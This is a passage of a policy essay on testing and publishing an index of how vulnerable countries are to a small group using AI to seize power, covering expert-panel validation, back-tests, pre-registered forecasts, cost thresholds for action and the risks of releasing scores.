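A panel ranks ten countries by how easily a small group there could use AI to take power, before its members see any scores. The experts who set the weights shouldn't sit on this panel, because they would partly be agreeing with themselves. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the panel's ranking matches the index:

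ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a country's two ranks and *n* is the number of countries. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. If the squared differences add up to 66, ρ is 1 − 396/990, or 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of ten countries would match at least that well about 4 percent of the time.

The index fails the test if its scores have a correlation near zero with the panel's. It also fails if a simple ranking by democracy score matches the panel just as well, because the AI indicators would then have added nothing that the experts recognised. If the experts disagree widely, the test is inconclusive. Even a good match is only weak support for the index, since the experts and the assessor read the same reports and may share the same mistakes.

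### A back-test on older technology

Earlier technologies also let governments control people with fewer staff. With facial recognition, for example, a few operators can search for a face that hundreds of officers would otherwise have to spot. The assessor can score countries as they were before they bought such a system, using only documents from that time, and then track their democracy scores for five years.

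The index multiplies capability by weakness of safeguards, so the damage should be greatest where a government has both the tool and weak safeguards. These invented figures, on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1, show what a pass would look like:

| Average change in democracy score | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't buy the system | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Bought the system | −0.01 | −0.08 |

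Buying the system is associated with an extra fall of 0.01 where safeguards are strong and 0.05 where they are weak. If these two figures were equal, the case for multiplying would be weaker. If buyers did no worse than non-buyers anywhere, the assessor would have learned nothing about this technology from the capability score.

A passing result would still be ambiguous, because a government that plans to arrest its opponents is more likely to buy the cameras. The comparison with AI is also loose. Police still had to make the arrests, so the test provides little evidence about machines that could use force themselves.

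### Predictions registered in advance

Events smaller than a coup happen often enough to test the index. A government might abolish the body that reviews its AI systems, or use an automated system to cut off opponents' benefits or track their movements. The assessor predicts that countries with high scores will have more of these events, and files the prediction with a public registry before the forecast period begins.

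The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on African coups is a good template because it defined a coup, set a time window and specified the kind of evidence that would settle the question. Forecasters could similarly estimate whether, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a country's government will remove an outside body's power to inspect AI used by the police, army or tax authority. A law, a decree or two independent news reports would count as proof.

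The scoring rules also need to be published in advance. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), which drew 24 entries from 13 teams, set out its accuracy measures and the benchmark models that entrants had to beat. The teams forecast deaths in armed conflict, but the same procedure would work for coups, with a ranking of countries by democracy score as the benchmark.

If the assessor compares the 30 highest-scoring countries with the 30 lowest, six events in the high-scoring group and two in the low-scoring group would look like a success, but luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in eight. A split of twelve to four would happen by luck only about 2 percent of the time. An even split would be a failure, unless the high-scoring governments were better at hiding what they did. A ruler who faces no review of AI systems has none to remove, so the question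 about removing review should cover only countries where some review exists.

### When a probability justifies action

The usual rule for acting on a forecast compares two costs. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event would have happened. Doing nothing costs *L* if it happens, so the expected cost is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives an example from weather forecasting. If the chance of rain is 10 percent, people should take precautions that cost less than 10 percent of the loss they would prevent.

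The rule assumes that the action removes the whole risk. If it removes only a share *e*, the threshold rises to *C* / (*e* × *L*). *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) applies similar reasoning to peacekeepers. Whether sending them is worthwhile depends on how large a reduction in conflict policymakers want, how likely the mission is to achieve it, and how its cost compares with the cost of continued fighting. Governments can reasonably decide differently, because a neighbouring country may lose more from the fighting than a distant one.

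Suppose a country has annual output of $20 billion and a 4 percent chance of a successful coup this year, the chance Ward and Beger gave Turkey for 2017. Aya and Tucker (2026), in an IMF working paper, estimate that a coup cuts growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the next five years. If the gap in output widens steadily from 2.3 to 5 percent, the losses add up to about 22 percent of one year's output, or $4.4 billion.

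For the cost of acting, SIPRI's scenarios for preventing armed conflict assume $100 million, $500 million or $1 billion a year. The results for this country are:

| Cost of acting | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Act at 4 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | All | 2.3% | Yes |
| $100 million | Half | 4.5% | No |
| $500 million | All | 11.4% | No |

The middle row is the most realistic, but whether it justifies acting depends on the size of the loss, which is disputed. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) put the combined cost of the 2008 coup in Guinea and the 2012 coup in Mali at $12–13.5 billion over five years, according to ADF's *New report counts cost of coups* (2024). That averages at least $6 billion per coup, which would lower the row's threshold to about 3 percent and justify acting. But Cebotari and colleagues found that growth returns to normal about a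 year after a successful coup, which suggests a smaller loss. None of these figures includes a monetary value for deaths or lost political rights.

Counting later crises can change the result much more. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues estimate in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (2024) that each dollar spent on preventing armed conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence. Their model includes deaths, displacement and the tendency of one conflict to lead to another. Those returns can't be applied to coups, most of which kill far fewer people. But a coup also makes another one more likely, and the one-year calculation leaves that out.

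### Why the rule doesn't work on an index score

The lowest vulnerability score among the three invented countries in the worked example, 0.34, is far above every threshold in the table, so anyone who treated the scores as probabilities would act in all three. Squaring all the scores would leave the ranking unchanged but turn 0.34 into 0.12, so the number of countries above a threshold depends on an arbitrary scale.

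*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the decision whether to pay for a review of an answer before releasing it to show when a wrong probability adds cost. The true probability gives the lowest avoidable cost at every ratio of *C* to *L*, and a wrong one costs extra only when it leads to a different action. If a country's true risk is 0.3 percent, someone who read its score of 0.66 as a probability would spend $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $13 million.

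Even a coup model's forecasts need checking before anyone acts on them. Ward and Beger's 2017 forecasts were probably too high overall. If the correction for coup attempts also applies to successful coups, a forecast of 4 percent becomes 2.4 percent, barely above the lowest threshold in the table.

The assessor can still use the rule by working out how high the risk must be to justify an action. Suppose an outside audit of the AI used by the presidential guard costs $5 million a year and would halve the risk of an AI-enabled coup. With the same loss of $4.4 billion, the audit is worth paying for if the annual risk is above 0.23 percent. If an expert panel's estimates run from 0.5 to 3 percent, the audit makes sense whichever expert is right. If they run from 0.05 to 3 percent, the decision depends on which experts the assessor believes. The assessor can use the index to help choose which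 countries to put before the panel.

### What happened to earlier warnings

According to *Predicting Regime Change*, One Earth Future's executive director told The Washington Post that the organization gave up CoupCast partly because he doubted that its forecasts affected policy. CoupCast had correctly predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, the year of the handover, so his doubts were about whether anyone would act on a good forecast. This is one person's view, reported second-hand, and it doesn't prove that no official ever used the forecasts.

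*How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by fp21, describes a review that found robust evidence for the value of quantitative prediction and human forecasting. The reviewer thought the most important question was the extent to which better forecasts improve policy results, which is much harder to show. The Igarapé Institute (2020), a Brazilian think tank, reported that many UN member states were sceptical about conflict prevention because diplomats found it hard to justify spending without visible returns. Preventing a coup has no visible return, and a country with a 4 percent risk would avoid a coup 24 times out of 25 without any intervention.

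Several governments and UN bodies are building early-warning systems or have added forecasts from ViEWS, an academic project on armed conflict, to the dashboards their officials consult, according to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. But officials can see a forecast without acting on it, and there is little public evidence that any government has changed course because of a coup forecast.

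Regional and international bodies have done more to explain coups after they happen than to forecast them. UNDP (2026) analysed the 2025 events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin by separating structural causes, developing political tensions and immediate triggers. The African Union's Peace and Security Council has a mandate that includes preventive diplomacy, so it could receive a warning. But Masunda argues that traditional early-warning systems rely too much on outdated indicators and subjective judgement, and his alternative, a system with human oversight, is still a proposal.

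The Council on Foreign Relations guide *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* notes that policymakers often have to act with limited leverage before they know whether a takeover will succeed. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) observes in its study of Pearl Harbor that leaders prefer to put off commitments until they are essential, which encourages analysts to delay warnings. In its model, analysts consider what the leader stands to lose instead of using their own preferences. The people running an index could apply this idea by asking each user to write down, before seeing any scores, what they would do about a high one and what they would stand to lose by doing it.

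### How publication can backfire

Governments can improve a score without reducing the risk of a coup. A president could set up an audit body and give it no staff, or buy robots from a second supplier that uses the first one's software. The best defence is to score what institutions have done, such as carrying out inspections or refusing orders, and to ignore laws that nobody has yet applied.

Leaders could also use a high score against their rivals. A president might cite it to dismiss independent commanders or declare an emergency, and then put all military AI under his own office. That would remove some of the people who could stop him. Publishing a separate score for each group would help, because it would often show that the president's own office is the greatest danger. The assessor should also state in advance which supposed remedies would raise the score.

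Detailed findings could help plotters. If a report showed that one technician could redirect every robot in the presidential guard, they would know whom to recruit. Even a general score might help them, because soldiers want to be on the winning side, and officers who read that the government is weak may expect others to join a coup. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that the expectation of violence lowers asset prices, so publishing a high risk score could also damage a country's economy and add to its instability.

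A low score can falsely reassure people. Africa Is Country's *A year of coups* (2014) points out that Egypt was missing from a list of countries at risk of coups that The Washington Post published for 2013. The army removed President Morsi that July. Mueller and colleagues found that the list of fragile states used by the World Bank and the IMF also left out 77 percent of the high-risk countries with recent violence. An AI index should show how much evidence supports each low score and mark countries that could buy advanced systems quickly.

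### Public or restricted release

Cebotari and colleagues, economists at the IMF, say that officials can use their model to monitor fragile countries, but they don't report results for countries that had a high forecast and no coup, "given understandable sensitivities". This protects those countries, but outsiders can't examine the 16 false alarms among the 25 highest forecasts or check which of those countries had a coup later. Ward and Beger published their results for such countries, so outsiders can check them.

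Releasing the scores only to officials is also a problem when the danger comes from the government. A president planning a self-coup would learn which safeguards the assessor considers strongest, while the legislature and the courts would not. Any restricted version should therefore go to legislators, judges and election monitors as well as ministers.

A sealed forecast would meet some of the IMF's concerns. The operator would publish a short code calculated from the file of scores, then release the file two years later. Changing any score in the file would change the code. But Davidson expects the danger from AI to appear and be settled within about four years, so a two-year delay could make the warning useless. It makes more sense to publish the method, the broad classes and the scores for laws and institutions immediately, and to withhold only details that would help an attacker, such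 as the names of offices and the weaknesses of particular systems.

Few organisations could run such an index credibly. AI companies and governments would be scoring themselves, and the IMF, the UN and the African Union answer to governments the index would rate, though it would be useful to send them the scores. The best choice is probably a group of universities in several countries whose researchers already collect expert ratings on this scale, as V-Dem's do. CoupCast's public estimates stopped in the year it changed hands, so the group would need many years of funding from sources the index doesn't score. It should also let outside statisticians recalculate the results, protect coders who live under the governments they assess, and announce in advance which test failures would make it withdraw the scores.
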